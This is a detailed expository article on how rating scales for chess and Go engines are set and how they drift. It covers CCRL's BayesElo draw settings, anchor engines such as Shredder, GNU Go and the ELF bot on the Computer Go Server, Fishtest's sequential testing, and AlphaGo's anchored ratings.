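The Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), which began in 2005, instead collect games from volunteers and fit them all at once with BayesElo. The blitz list computed on 16 May covered 1,961,809 games by 2,782 programs (CCRL, 2026). A separate list for Fischer Random chess, in which the pieces start on shuffled squares, had 808,907 games by 562 programs in February (CCRL, 2026). Banks's *Stockfish 15 64-bit 1CPU and 4CPU Gauntlets for CCRL 40/15* gives an older count of 1,394,344 games by 3,092 programs for the slower 40/15 list. A rival group, CEGT, is about as large, with 2,097,935 games in its main list in February 2026 (Schüle, 2026, *CEGT*).

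The fit determines only the rating differences between engines, so the operators add a constant, the offset, to every rating to bring the numbers into a familiar range. The fit also depends on its settings. In January 2024, a change of settings moved ratings further than SSDF's largest correction had.

The setting that mattered governs draws. BayesElo does not count a draw simply as half a win. It has a separate parameter, drawElo, written d below, and leaving aside the advantage of playing White it assumes that

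$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A+d)/400}}$$

with the same formula for B and the remaining probability going to a draw. The software's default value of 97.3 dates from about 2006 and implies that equal opponents draw 27% of their games. Engines have since become much stronger and draw far more often. A CCRL tester who posts as Modern Times (2024), in *CCRL question re bayeselo*, found with Ordo that equal opponents on the 40/15 list drew 49.6% of the time. His colleague Gabor Szots let BayesElo estimate drawElo from the same games and got 194, which implies 51%.

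The higher the draw rate assumed in a model, the larger the rating difference that corresponds to a given score. Before the software rescales the ratings, a 60% score means a lead of 76 points with the old draw value and 94 with the new one. This is consistent with CCRL's announcement that all its lists now took the draw and White-advantage values from their own games, and that the ratings had spread out to about the same width as Ordo's.

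Marcel Vanthoor, who writes the engine Rustic, asked in *CCRL rating list* (Vanthoor, 2024) why many engines in the middle and lower parts of the blitz list had dropped by about 120 points while Stockfish seemed to have gained about 50. He had expected his current version to enter at 2170 and now expected 2050. Kaufman, replying to him, estimated that ratings had moved a little over 10% further away from a point at 3000 or slightly higher. With 3000 as the centre, a 10% stretch would have lowered an engine at 2170 by only 83 points, so either the stretch was larger at the bottom or the centre was higher.

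The fitted value is better than the default, but no single value can suit the whole list. Stronger chess players draw more often, and most rating systems ignore this (Glickman 2025, *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*). On CCRL's blitz list, which covers a very wide range of ratings, Quanticade Cronus 3.0 (rated 3728) drew 89% of its games and AnMon 5.75 (rated 2505) drew 22%, although both scored close to 50%. BayesElo assumes that the draw rate depends only on the rating difference, so its value is too low for the top engines and too high for the bottom ones. Kaufman expected the ratings to stay compressed at the top and stretched at the bottom for this reason.

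A high draw rate also limits the rating difference that any method can show. If 85% of the games between two engines are draws and one engine wins all the rest, its score is 57.5%, a lead of only 53 points. Successive versions of a top engine therefore have similar ratings, and chance can put them in the wrong order. Sicilian101 (2024) complained in *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?* that the 40/15 list placed Stockfish 17 below Stockfish 16.1, and both below a development version from June 2023. Graham Banks of CCRL replied that the testers still had hundreds of games to run.

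Engine testers disagree over whether lists like this suffer from inflation. Kominek says they don't, arguing that inflation comes from updating ratings game by game and letting new players bring in points, and that a simultaneous fit does neither. Stefan Pohl, who runs his own list, replied in the same thread that computer ratings always inflate, and gave SSDF as his example. Kominek is right about the mechanism, but Stockfish's rating still rose by about 50 points in January 2024 with no change in its play, and anyone comparing its December and February ratings would have mistaken the rise for progress.

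### Pinning one engine

Some list operators fix one well-known engine at a chosen rating instead of using an arbitrary constant. SCCT, a private list from 2021, used Ordo with Shredder 13 fixed at 3275. Each of its 23 engines played 20 games against every other engine, for 440 games per engine and 5,060 in total. Shredder scored 45.9%, and Stockfish 13 topped the list with a score of 83.8% and a rating of 3604.

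The Grand Unified Rating List anchored its ratings to a weaker and older engine, Fruit 2.1, fixed at 2700. Its compilers pooled 6,307,784 games from SSDF, CCRL, CEGT and about a dozen other sources. They hoped that so much data would make up for the differences in hardware, time control and test conditions (*GURL2 Introduction*, 2016). But more games reduce only random error. If Fruit played most of its games on slow computers and a newer engine played on fast ones, part of the measured rating gap would come from the hardware, and more games under the same conditions would not remove it.

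Pinning one engine's rating makes the ratings easy to reproduce and to compare over time, but any error in that engine's results carries over to every other engine's rating. Shredder's 440 games, about half of them drawn, give a standard error of about 12 points.

Shredder 13 was rated 3283 on CCRL's blitz list in May 2026, within 8 points of SCCT's value. The gap could grow if CCRL changes its fit again, because SCCT's value would stay the same.

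### What can still drift

The table compares the methods. None of them fixes everything that affects a rating.

| How operators set the scale | What stays fixed | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Games against people (SSDF's early lists) | The intended match with human ratings | Every rating, whenever the operators shift the list; the width of the scale compared with human ratings |
| Fit of the whole pool plus a constant (CCRL) | Programs, reference hardware speed, the constant | The width of the scale, with the settings and the draw rate; the mix of opponents |
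| One pinned engine (SCCT, the Grand Unified list) | One program and its number | All other ratings, with the anchor's luck and choice of opponents; test conditions, if the operator pools different sources |

Hardware is the easiest of these to control. CCRL's volunteers have different computers, so each adjusts the time control to give an engine roughly the same amount of calculation on every machine. According to CCRL's testing conditions, the group first calibrated with a particular build of the engine Crafty. Testers timed Crafty's built-in benchmark and divided the number of seconds by 1.2 to get the minutes allowed for 40 moves, so a machine that took 55 seconds played at 40 moves in 46 minutes. CCRL now calibrates with Stockfish 10, and the standard is 40 moves in 15 minutes on an Intel i7-4770K. Stockfish 10 is a frozen program used to set the clock instead of the ratings. It predates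 the neural networks that modern engines use to judge positions, so a new processor could speed up those networks more than it speeds up the benchmark, which would give modern engines slightly too much time.

The time control changes how far apart the ratings are. De Billoëz started his thread because Stockfish 17.1 was rated almost 3800 on CCRL's blitz list and about 3600 on its slower one, and he concluded that at least one figure must be wrong. Kominek replied that the lists were separate pools with no games between them, and that fast games produce larger rating differences between engines, while better play at long time controls narrows them. Playing games across the two lists would connect them, but he says CCRL's testers have shown no interest in doing so.

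Opening books, the stored moves from which engines start their games, also affect ratings. CCRL requires general books of at most 12 moves, switches off each engine's own book, and forbids engines to learn from earlier games. The ban on learning keeps the players frozen, because an engine that stores its mistakes plays slightly differently in later games. SSDF tested many engines with their own books, and in its 2023 list it credited Rebel 16.2's rating of 3544 to the engine together with the book Jeroen Noomen made for it. A new book could change that rating even if the engine stayed the same.

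The last source of drift is the choice of opponents. CCRL's testers choose which matches to run, within a few limits. They normally play 30 games per pair, or 60 for interesting pairs, with a maximum of 100, and they avoid pairing engines more than about 400 points apart. In *CCRL 40/4 lists updated (28th July 2012)* (2012), a contributor argued that an engine that stopped playing weak engines, or "minnows", would lose points and look weaker until it played them again, so a fair test needs opponents of varied strength.

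These conditions explain why a rating means little without the name of its list. CEGT rated Stockfish 18 at 3612 in February 2026. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rated it at 3829 on the Chess324 list, which has its own altered starting positions, and at 4093 for Fischer Random chess. The same update announced that the tester in charge had restarted the Chess324 list from scratch, so that list's earlier ratings belong to a different pool.

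### A standard set of reference engines

A set of agreed reference engines could connect these pools. In the TalkChess discussion *Reference Engines?* (Vanthoor, 2021), the programmer Daniel Infuehr proposed building special versions of Stockfish rated 1000, 1500, 2000, 2500, 3000 and 3250, and higher as needed. Their ratings would hold in games against one another and match CCRL's list as closely as possible. A developer could then play a new engine against them at home and estimate where it would stand on CCRL, or on any other list that included them. Vanthoor suggested defining each reference by how many positions it examines per second, because an engine can examine more positions in two minutes on a modern processor than on an old Pentium.

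Roland Tomasi liked the idea but objected to taking all the references from one engine. An engine may do very well against A and badly against B even when A and B have equal ratings. All versions of Stockfish share its way of searching and evaluating positions, so a new engine suited to that style would score too well against every version. The results would all give similarly inflated ratings, so adding more versions would not reveal the problem. Tomasi thought a sound set might need about 30 versions of each of five different engines, and doubted anybody would do the work.

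He also considered gaps of 250 or 500 points far too large, because in his experience the measured difference becomes exaggerated once one engine is about 100 points better. This objection concerns the shape of the rating curve, and playing the references against engines rated between them would settle it. Random error is not a reason to avoid wide spacing, since even with references every 500 points, a new engine would score between 19% and 81% against the nearest one.

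Vanthoor himself did without special references. He ran quick matches to find engines of about Rustic's strength, then chose ten from CCRL's list, five above his estimate and five below, about 50 points apart, and played 100 games against each. The results were close for three early versions:

| Version of Rustic | Vanthoor's estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha 1 | 1650–1700 | 1677 |
| Alpha 2 | 1800–1850 | 1817 |
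| Alpha 3 | 1850–1890 | 1870 |

Alpha 2 was first rated 1760 after playing very poorly against one engine, and its rating recovered when it met another that suited it. The next version, Rustic 4, performed at 2130 against some opponents and 2210 against others, with an average of 2160. Luck alone could explain this 80-point spread, without good and bad match-ups. The standard error over 100 games with a normal share of draws is about 29 points, so ten such results would span nearly 90 points by chance. The standard error over all 1,000 games is only about 9 points.

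This method takes its scale from CCRL, so it fails when CCRL changes the scale, as Vanthoor found in 2024. It also uses opponents that the engine's author knows well. Vanthoor uses the name "reference engine" only for programs such as TSCP and VICE, which other authors already try to beat. If an author keeps the changes that score best against TSCP, TSCP becomes part of the selection and can no longer serve as a held-out opponent for that engine.

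### Leela Chess Zero against weaker engines

The best evidence that a rating can depend on the opponents comes from a test Kai Laskos ran in September 2018. He had noticed that Leela Chess Zero, which chooses its moves with a neural network and a search method different from that of the leading engines of the time, was failing to win from winning positions against weaker opponents. *Leela doesn't obey well the Elo curve set by regular engines* reports the test, in which one fixed version of Leela played 72 games against each of several groups of three conventional engines. Those engines' ratings came from another tester's list and had very small errors.

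| Opponents' average rating | Leela's score | Leela's rating by the normal formula | Leela's rating by Laskos's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3380 | 41.7% | 3322 | 3235 |
| 3069 | 59.7% | 3137 | 3240 |
| 2855 | 70.8% | 3009 | 3240 |
| 2274 | 92.4% | 2707 | about 3360 |

Leela's rating was 185 points lower (±69 at two standard deviations) against the second-strongest group of opponents than against the strongest, and it kept falling as the opponents got weaker. If its true rating were 3322, Leela should have scored 99.8% against the weakest group, dropping about a fifth of a point in 72 games, but it dropped five and a half points. Chris Whittington had reached the same conclusion from a separate tournament, in which Leela lost to weak opponents about as often as to strong ones. Against seven opponents, ordered from strongest to weakest, Leela lost 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 2 games, while the engine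 Andscacs lost 7, 4, 4, 3, 5, 1 and 1.

Branko Radovanović's proposed explanation was that an engine crashing in 20% of its games can never score more than 80%, however weak the opponent, so it can never appear more than 241 points stronger than any opponent. Sudden tactical blunders would have a similar but milder effect. Laskos agreed that this roughly fitted his results, but added that very weak engines would fail to punish many of the blunders.

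He then found a simple correction, replacing the 400 in the Elo formula with 1,000. The last column of the table applies this formula to his scores. The ratings he posted for the first three groups are about 100 points higher, apparently by mistake, but agree with one another equally well. He had chosen the 1,000 to fit those three groups, so their agreement is weak evidence for the formula. The fourth group was a real test because he predicted beforehand that Leela would appear 380 points stronger than that group. The result was 433 points, with an uncertainty of 138, which rules out the normal formula but only loosely constrains the new one.

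A developer who rated this version of Leela against the strongest group and later switched to the next strongest would have recorded a loss of 185 points, even though the program had not changed. Improvements would also look too small. By Laskos's formula, a gap of 100 points on the conventional engines' scale shows up as only 40 when Leela plays them.

### Language models on the Lichess scale

A recent public rating list for language models that play chess similarly depends on its anchors. To make the models' ratings comparable with those of people on Lichess, a free chess website, it uses opponents whose ratings never change. Several are Maia engines, neural networks trained to play like people at particular levels. They have played thousands of games on Lichess, so their ratings are based on results against human players. A stronger engine, Eubos, covers the top of the range, and a program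 that moves at random covers the bottom. The list uses Glicko-2, a rating system related to Elo that also tracks each rating's uncertainty, and starts every new model at 1500.

Some anchors' ratings are better measured than others. The Maia engines have real Lichess records, though their live ratings may drift slightly while the frozen copies do not change. Eubos searches ahead, so its strength depends on its thinking time, and the operators always give it 15 minutes per game plus ten seconds a move. The random mover's rating of 400 is the lowest that Lichess allows. If its results would have put it at −200, a model that scores 50% against it would appear 600 points too strong, while the rating of a model that plays mostly against Maia engines would hardly be affected.

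Illegal moves can cause the same kind of trouble as Leela's blunders. A model that tries an illegal move gets one more attempt, and a second illegal move loses the game. A model that forfeits a tenth of its games this way can't score above 90%, so games against the random mover alone could never rate it above about 782, however well it plays the rest. Its rating will therefore depend on which anchors it plays. The operators also expect language models to do worse against people, who are better than these engines at finding and exploiting a consistent weakness.

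The Computer Chess Index (2026) tried to place conventional engines on the Lichess scale and found that Lichess ratings were roughly its own ratings divided by 1.8225, plus 987. Two engines 1,000 points apart on the index would therefore be only about 550 apart on Lichess. The project has not applied the formula to its list because it found several reasons for caution. Such a formula sets both the level and the spread of the ratings, whereas SSDF's corrections set only the level.

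### How Stockfish tests its own changes

The rating lists measure finished engines. During development, programmers have to judge hundreds of small changes, most of them worth a few rating points at best. Stockfish's developers use Fishtest, which spreads test games over volunteers' computers. A version with the proposed change plays against the current version of Stockfish, and a sequential test determines when to stop.

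A sequential test compares two hypotheses, for example that the change is worth nothing and that it is worth 2 points. As results come in, it computes the logarithm of how much more likely they are under the second hypothesis than under the first. If $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the expected scores under the two hypotheses, $\bar{x}$ is the actual average score over n games and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single result, this is approximately

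$$LLR = \frac{n\,(s_1-s_0)}{\sigma^2}\left(\bar{x}-\frac{s_0+s_1}{2}\right)$$

With a 5% risk of error on each side, the test accepts the change when the figure reaches +2.94, the natural logarithm of 0.95/0.05, and rejects it at −2.94. The next table gives the average length of such a test when half the games are draws.

| True gain from the change | Chance that it passes | Average number of games |
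|---|---|---|
| −4 points | almost none | 18,000 |
| 0 | 5% | 80,000 |
| 1 point | 50% | 131,000 |
| 2 points | 95% | 80,000 |
| 6 points | almost certain | 18,000 |

A test of fixed length with the same error rates would need about 163,000 games every time. The sequential test saves the most games when a change is clearly good or clearly bad. Playing each opening twice with colours reversed and counting the pair as one result saves further games, because it removes the luck of getting the better side.

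A change that passes in fast games normally has to pass again in slower ones. If 1,000 worthless changes were tested at both speeds, about 50 would pass the first test by luck and two or three would pass both. Adding up the measured gains of the accepted changes still does not give total progress, because a test that stops as soon as the results look good enough tends to stop on a lucky run.

Each accepted change also becomes part of the next opponent, so the opponent is fixed only within a single test. To measure progress over months, the developers separately play the current version against a fixed past release, which serves as an anchor with its rating held at zero. These matches run to tens of thousands of games. A match of 40,000 games, half of them drawn, has a standard error of about 1.2 points, which is easily small enough to check whether many small gains have added up to a real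 one.

When a newer release becomes the reference, the measured lead resets to zero, and total progress has to be estimated by adding the gains between successive releases. If each of five releases beats its predecessor by 40 points, the estimated total is 200, but a direct match between the oldest and newest versions might show a much smaller gain. If the oldest version still drew 60% of the games, the newest could score at most 70%, a lead of 147 points. Developers can measure this effect by also playing each new release against the one two steps back.

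### Testing against itself or against other engines

Engine authors have long disagreed about whether a match between versions of one engine is a good guide to its strength against other engines. The main argument for self-testing is that it needs fewer games. Comparing two versions through a pool of other engines means rating both against the pool, which takes four times as many games as a direct match for the same precision, so the 80,000-game test above would need 320,000. Reusing the old version's games reduces this number, but only until the author accepts a change and the new version becomes the baseline.

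The rating lists give an idea of how large a gain must be to show up in games against foreign opponents. CEGT's main list rated version 5.0 of the engine Tarnished 68 points above version 4.0, with an error margin of 13 points after 2,302 games. That is more than precise enough for a new release, but shrinking the margin to 2 points would take about 97,000 games, and even then a gain of 1 or 2 points could not be confirmed.

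Some authors argue that self-testing exaggerates differences in strength, because two versions of an engine evaluate most positions the same way and the stronger one can exploit mistakes it no longer makes. In Kominek's records, Stockfish 11 scored 56.4% over 648 games against a copy of itself that could examine only half as many positions per move, a lead of 45 rating points. When he fitted all his games together, including those against other versions, the gap was only 15 points. With equal calculation, Stockfish 11 led Stockfish 10 by 39 points in their direct match and 28 in the overall fit.

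Kominek had run a more extreme experiment earlier, on New Year's Day 2023. At up to 262,144 positions per move, a large group of engines played one another, with ratings anchored to the engine Gaviota 1.0. Above that limit, each version of Stockfish played only against itself, with different amounts of calculation. The self-play ratings of Stockfish 10 and 11 passed 4000 and were still rising, while those of versions 12 to 15.1, which use neural networks, levelled off at around 3600. Stockfish 10 also finished above Stockfish 11. This order was wrong, since Stockfish 11 won their direct match and Kominek had no doubt that version 15.1 would easily beat version 10.

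Kominek's explanation is that the newer versions could always secure a draw from some of the starting positions, even against a copy of themselves with far more calculation, which limited the gap between the copies. Among the older versions, the copies with more calculation kept finding mistakes to exploit in the weaker ones. He was describing a three-year-old experiment from memory, and it varied the amount of calculation instead of the program, so it does not show that Fishtest accepts bad changes. A direct match still shows which of the two versions does better against the other. But an estimate of an engine's strength against other opponents can be off by hundreds of points when it is based on a long chain of such matches, and this error is far outside the error bars that the rating software prints. Kominek's remedy was to play as many games as possible between different versions, both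 stronger and weaker.

Using the two kinds of test for different purposes could satisfy both sides of the dispute. A direct match against the current version is the most efficient way to decide whether to keep a small change. A gauntlet like Vanthoor's, run only once per release against other authors' engines, can then measure how much of the accumulated gain carries over to opponents that weren't used to choose the changes.

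## The Computer Go Server and its GNU Go anchor

The Computer Go Server (CGOS) automates the work that volunteers do for the chess rating lists. According to computer-go.info's *Go Servers that support Go-playing bots*, a programmer connects a Go program over the internet, and the server schedules its games against the other programs online and rates the results. People cannot play there. SourceForge, which hosts Don Dailey's original project, gives its purpose as testing and rating programs on the small 9×9 board. A version for the full 19×19 board followed. Any program that supports the Go Text Protocol, a standard set of text commands, can join through a client such as Nentwich's *Python CGOS Client* (2009).

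CGOS publishes two ratings for each established program. The standings page shows a running rating, which changes after each game. A separate list gives ratings from a BayesElo fit to the full game record and includes a program once it has played 100 games, according to Satorian in *CGOS Bot Operators Community*. For most of the server's history, the anchor was GNU Go, a free program built mainly on hand-written Go knowledge, and its rating was fixed at 1800.

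### What it takes to freeze GNU Go

Hiroshi Yamashita, who runs the server, posted the anchor's exact settings to the Computer-go mailing list. They include details not given in the anchor's account name, Gnugo-3.7.10-a1.

| Setting | What it does |
|---|---|
| Version 3.7.10, 32-bit binary | Fixes the code and the build |
| `--min-level 10 --max-level 10` | Stops GNU Go from varying its effort to suit the clock |
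| `--chinese-rules` | Scores by area, counting both stones and territory |
| `--positional-superko` | Forbids any move that repeats an earlier board position |
| `--capture-all-dead` | Makes GNU Go capture dead stones before it stops playing |

Yamashita says he uses the 32-bit binary because 64-bit GNU Go "has some problems", which he does not describe. Evidently, builds with the same version number do not necessarily play the same.

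The rules flags also affect strength. CGOS counts every stone left on the board as alive, so a program that stops playing while dead enemy stones remain can lose a game it would otherwise have won. An operator, roy7, warned users of another program, Leela, about this in Satorian's thread. If GNU Go ran without the relevant flag, it would lose games this way, and because its rating cannot fall, its opponents' ratings would rise instead.

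The other players on CGOS are often less well documented. Operators choose their own hardware and settings. In 2017, an operator called kris entered Leela 0.10 three times, and its ratings spanned 503 points: 2811 with 10,000 playouts (simulated continuations) per move and no graphics card, 3063 with 50,000 playouts, and 3314 with 100,000 playouts and a faster card. A forum user wrote in *Home-made Elo ratings for some engines* (2018) that he was calculating his own ratings partly because it was so hard to find out exactly what had produced the CGOS ratings.

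The conditions of play can change even when GNU Go is frozen. *CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) plots the highest ratings since 2006, with GNU Go at 1800 throughout. The server was down from 2012 to 2015, and when it returned, the time limit on the large board was 15 minutes instead of 20. On the small board, White's compensation for moving second had changed from 7.5 points to 7. A program that used all its time would have become slightly weaker under the shorter limit, while GNU Go at a fixed level would have played much as before.

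### The top of the scale sinks

Yamashita's graph shows that programs improved slowly on the large board while they relied on Monte Carlo search, which judges moves by playing out many random games, and then improved sharply when deep neural networks arrived in 2016. By 2017 Leela 0.10.5 had a BayesElo rating of 3764, almost 2,000 points above the anchor. Games against GNU Go could no longer provide much information about programs that strong.

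The effect on the running ratings showed clearly in LZ_05db_ELFv2_p800, the open-source program Leela Zero using network weights from Facebook's ELF OpenGo project, with 800 playouts per move. Its running rating was 3102, while its BayesElo rating was 3670, 568 points higher. Yamashita therefore fixed its rating at 3670, which made it a second anchor.

Direct games against GNU Go could hardly have settled which rating was right. A program rated 3102 should lose to GNU Go about once in 1,800 games, and one rated 3670 about once in 47,000. The ELF bot would have had to win about 5,400 games in a row before anyone could rule out the lower rating with 95% confidence.

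The correction probably dates from early 2021, though the exact day is uncertain. On 9 January, BayesElo rated the bot 3686, within 16 points of the number Yamashita chose. His 18 January list of changes to the server's code does not mention limiting games between anchors, but a later version does. Such a limit only makes sense once there are several anchors.

Yamashita explained the sinking with an example in which the ELF bot is alone at the top, rated 3600, and somebody connects a version of KataGo, a stronger open-source program, whose strength is 4000. The ELF bot drops to about 3550 and KataGo settles at about 3950. The gap of 400 points is correct, but both ratings are now 50 points too low. He thought this had happened repeatedly on the server. If each new leader lowered the ratings by 50 points, eleven or twelve of them would account for the whole 568 points.

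He did not explain the mechanism, but it looks like the reverse of rating inflation. A strong newcomer starts with a rating below its true strength and climbs by taking points from the programs it beats. Only games against an anchor can replace those points, since every other game just moves points between players. With K = 16, an ELF bot rated 3550 with a true strength of 3600 would gain about 0.00017 points per game against GNU Go. At that rate it would need about 300,000 games to recover, and the server had recorded only 731,369 games in total on the large board as of January 2021. Programs of intermediate strength could have passed points up to the strongest programs faster, but only if they were still playing.

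### Two explanations for the drift

Rémi Coulom, who wrote BayesElo, also writes the Go program Crazy Stone. On 6 January, Coulom (2021) reported in *CGOS rating has drifted a lot* that his new network won almost every game against the version he had connected three years earlier, yet had a lower rating. Even the BayesElo list seemed to have drifted. Coulom first suspected that strong programs were losing to weak ones on time, so Yamashita refitted the ratings without those games. In a third fit, Yamashita also removed games between related programs, such as Leela Zero against itself.

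| Games in the fit | Number of games | Highest rating | ELF bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 731,369 | 4762 | 3686 |
| Without losses on time | 721,122 | 5245 | 4005 |
| Also without games between related programs | 592,249 | 4958 | 3855 |

Losses on time made up only 1.4% of the games, but removing them raised the ELF bot's rating by 319 points. A strong program is expected to lose to a weak one so rarely that a few accidents can account for nearly all its losses. Losses on time did not explain the drift, however, because both new lists still ranked the old Crazy Stone ahead of the new one, an order Coulom called completely wrong.

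Later that month he connected another version, CrazyStone-57-TiV, and then found that it used the same network and hardware as the old CrazyStone-18.04. Some software details may have differed, but he expected the strength to be almost identical. BayesElo rated the old version 4065 and the new one 3618. He had in effect reintroduced a frozen opponent by accident, and the difference between the two ratings showed a drift of about 450 points in three years.

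In the thread *CGOS source on github* (Yamashita, 2021), he suggested that the cause was the departure of most of the old Monte Carlo programs. These programs easily beat GNU Go but lost easily to the neural networks, so they had linked the two through smaller gaps in strength. Without them, a neural network's rating depended on direct games against GNU Go and did not climb as high. Coulom attributed this to the Elo model, which he said is wrong when different kinds of program play one another. For instance, an occasional loss through a crash or an odd blind spot lowers a network's rating much more in direct games against GNU Go than in games against intermediate programs.

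Another contributor, uurtamo, blamed the shortage of programs at intermediate strengths, which leaves ratings bunched together. A strong program already loses very rarely to GNU Go, and each halving of that loss rate adds only about 120 points to its rating. If he is right, the formula could still be correct, and ratings would reach their proper level if programs could play enough games. He suggested removing GNU Go, which would stop the useless games but leave the scale without a fixed point unless another anchor replaced it.

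The shortage of informative games explains the running ratings well but the BayesElo drift less easily, because a whole-history fit keeps using the Monte Carlo programs' old games after those programs leave. However, newer networks may have few or no games against them. Yamashita saw three eras on the server, named after the programs Zen, Leela Zero and KataGo, with few games between Zen and Leela Zero.

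He had seen something similar when rating professional players of shogi, or Japanese chess. Ichiyo Shimizu, the strongest woman, scored 18% in 163 games against men and 65% in 523 games against women. Her rating was 1578 from all her games but 1286 without the games against women. Luck in her games against men cannot explain the 292-point difference, since the standard error of a rating from those games is only about 35 points. Either the few links between the two groups put the women's ratings at the wrong level, or a single rating could not describe her results against both groups.

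On 21 January Yamashita tried a fix that Coulom had requested. He gave the two nearly identical versions of Crazy Stone the same name, so that BayesElo treated them as one player linking the old games with the new.

| Player | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CrazyStone-18.04 (old) | 4065 | 3778 |
| CrazyStone-57-TiV (same network, reconnected) | 3618 | 3778 |
| Zen-15.7-3c1g (old) | 3999 | 3968 |
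| CrazyStone-81b-TiV (new) | 4032 | 4051 |

Yamashita thought the drift looked fixed for Crazy Stone but only slightly reduced for other programs. Coulom thought the drift was not fixed at all, since the old Zen's rating had hardly moved, and concluded that the Elo model was "too wrong for this data". The figures support him, because the shared player settled between its two former ratings while both groups' ratings barely changed. If the old and new groups had only lacked a good link, the ratings of the shared player's old group should have fallen with its own, so the other games must have been inconsistent with the new link.

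The renaming test does not show that the Monte Carlo programs' departure caused the contradiction. A direct test would be to refit the ratings from the old records without those programs' games and check whether the early neural networks' ratings dropped. Coulom said he would investigate with the data, but the thread contains no result.

### Blind spots in strong programs

The same discussion contains better evidence of why the model fails. A ladder is a chase in which one side keeps threatening to capture a group that flees diagonally across the board, and a single stone at the far end can decide the outcome. Leela Zero and ELF learned without being told whether ladders work, and they misjudge them with few playouts. Coulom noticed that a version of Crazy Stone with only 15 playouts per move had beaten a recent Leela Zero network twice, using very similar ladders. He expected such a weakness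 in a strong program to compress the ratings.

David Wu, who develops KataGo, described a second problem, involving an opening called the flying dagger. Between some pairs of programs, as many as 30% of games may follow it, and one side may fall into the same trap each time. He suggested starting games from a large sample of positions around move 20 of human professional games, and playing each position twice with colours reversed. Yamashita said he would think about a separate server for this. Wu considered the lack of opening variety the smaller part of the problem, because varied openings would not fix ladder blindness, and he thought a good variety of long-running programs mattered more.

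Brian Lee, another contributor, suggested weighting opponents so that duplicates count less. He imagined a server with one program that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and two that always play scissors. The rock player's Elo rating is too high because it meets scissors twice as often as paper. The method Lee had in mind gives rock and paper a weight of one third each and splits the last third between the two scissors players. This would suit a server full of Leela Zero and KataGo versions, but it corrects only the mix of opponents, not the lack of games between eras.

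### Strong anchors at fitted values

Fixing the ELF bot's rating gave strong programs an anchor that could sometimes beat them. In Yamashita's example, a KataGo with a true strength of 4000 but a rating of 3950 gains only about 0.00002 points per game against GNU Go. Against an ELF bot fixed at 3600, it gains about 0.4 points per game, enough to recover most of the missing 50 points within a few hundred games.

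An outside match suggests that the ELF bot was a good anchor for some versions of KataGo. In *Elf v2 @ 800 playouts*, a forum thread begun by Limeztone, the user Vargo reported that KataGo 1.3.1 had beaten ELF at 800 playouts by 34 games to 6 with equal time, a lead of about 300 points, give or take 77. But the best programs were already much stronger than the ELF bot. On 9 January 2021 the top program's BayesElo rating was 1,076 points higher, so it should have lost to the new anchor only about once in 490 games.

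The repair also depends on BayesElo's rating of 3670 for the ELF bot being right. That rating included losses on time, and without them it would have been about 4005. Yamashita fixed GNU Go at 1800 and the ELF bot at 3670, which set the width of the scale as well as its level, so an error of 300 points in the second anchor would stretch or compress the ratings between them.

Yamashita also fixed some other bots at their BayesElo values "temporarily", and planned to do the same for any old bots he found with BayesElo ratings. This adds useful opponents, but it risks anchoring programs of similar strength at very different ratings. If the two nearly identical versions of Crazy Stone had become anchors at 4065 and 3618, a third program of the same strength could have settled anywhere between those ratings, depending on how often it played each version.

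Using the ELF bot as an anchor also brings a known weakness into the scale. Wu reported that programs like it, at the 200 or 800 playouts common on CGOS, sometimes lose whole games because of ladders. A program that handles ladders well may therefore get a higher rating by playing against the ELF bot than against other opponents of equal strength. GNU Go, Leela Zero and the ELF weights are also free to download, so programmers can train their programs against either anchor, and CGOS cannot prevent this.

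### How the server is anchored now

According to the CGOS instructions in Yamashita's published code, an operator creates an anchor by adding a program's name and rating to a table of anchors in the server's database. The example is still Gnugo-3.7.10-a1 at 1800. Without such an entry, GNU Go's rating changes like any other player's. In a sample session from May 2023, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Computer Go Server*, the rating of a program called gnugo8 rises from 1702 to 1714.

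Two of the changes Yamashita lists affect the scale. New programs now start at the average rating of the active players, and the server schedules fewer games between anchors. Games between anchors cannot change either rating, so playing fewer of them saves time. But a match between two strong anchors can show that their fixed ratings are wrong, so playing fewer also leaves fewer chances to catch such errors.

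His instructions direct readers to a newer version of the server, written in Python, that includes his changes. Neither set of instructions lists the anchors in current use. GNU Go at 1800 is still the documented example, and the rule about games between anchors implies that the server has used several at once. The documentation does not state whether the ELF bot is still fixed at 3670 or what happened to the temporary anchors.

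## Self-play Go networks measured against a fixed outside program

The Computer Go Server compares programs by many different authors, but a team that trains a Go network by self-play can choose to rate its networks only against each other. DeepMind included several outside opponents when it rated AlphaGo. The volunteers behind Leela Zero used none for their official ratings, and test matches in 2018 suggest that those ratings rose about five times too fast.

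### AlphaGo's link to human ratings

DeepMind's AlphaGo combined neural networks with a tree search. AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a stronger version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. The later AlphaGo Zero learned only from games against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated these three versions and AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, in a tournament with five seconds a move.

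"Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" fitted its results with BayesElo and tied the scale to outside references by fixing the ratings of AlphaGo Fan and three older programs, Crazy Stone, Pachi and GNU Go, at their values from DeepMind's earlier paper. The fit also included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias".

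| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

These references anchor the lower part of the scale better than the top. AlphaGo Lee's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol implies a lead of 241 points, but with only five games the standard error is about 194. Crazy Stone is rated at about 1,900 in the chart in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), so it was far too weak to help rate the newest versions. The 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero therefore comes almost entirely from games among DeepMind's own programs. AlphaGo Zero also beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 in a separate match with two hours each, which implies a lead of 363 points. This agrees well with the 327 in the table, but the two programs are closely related.

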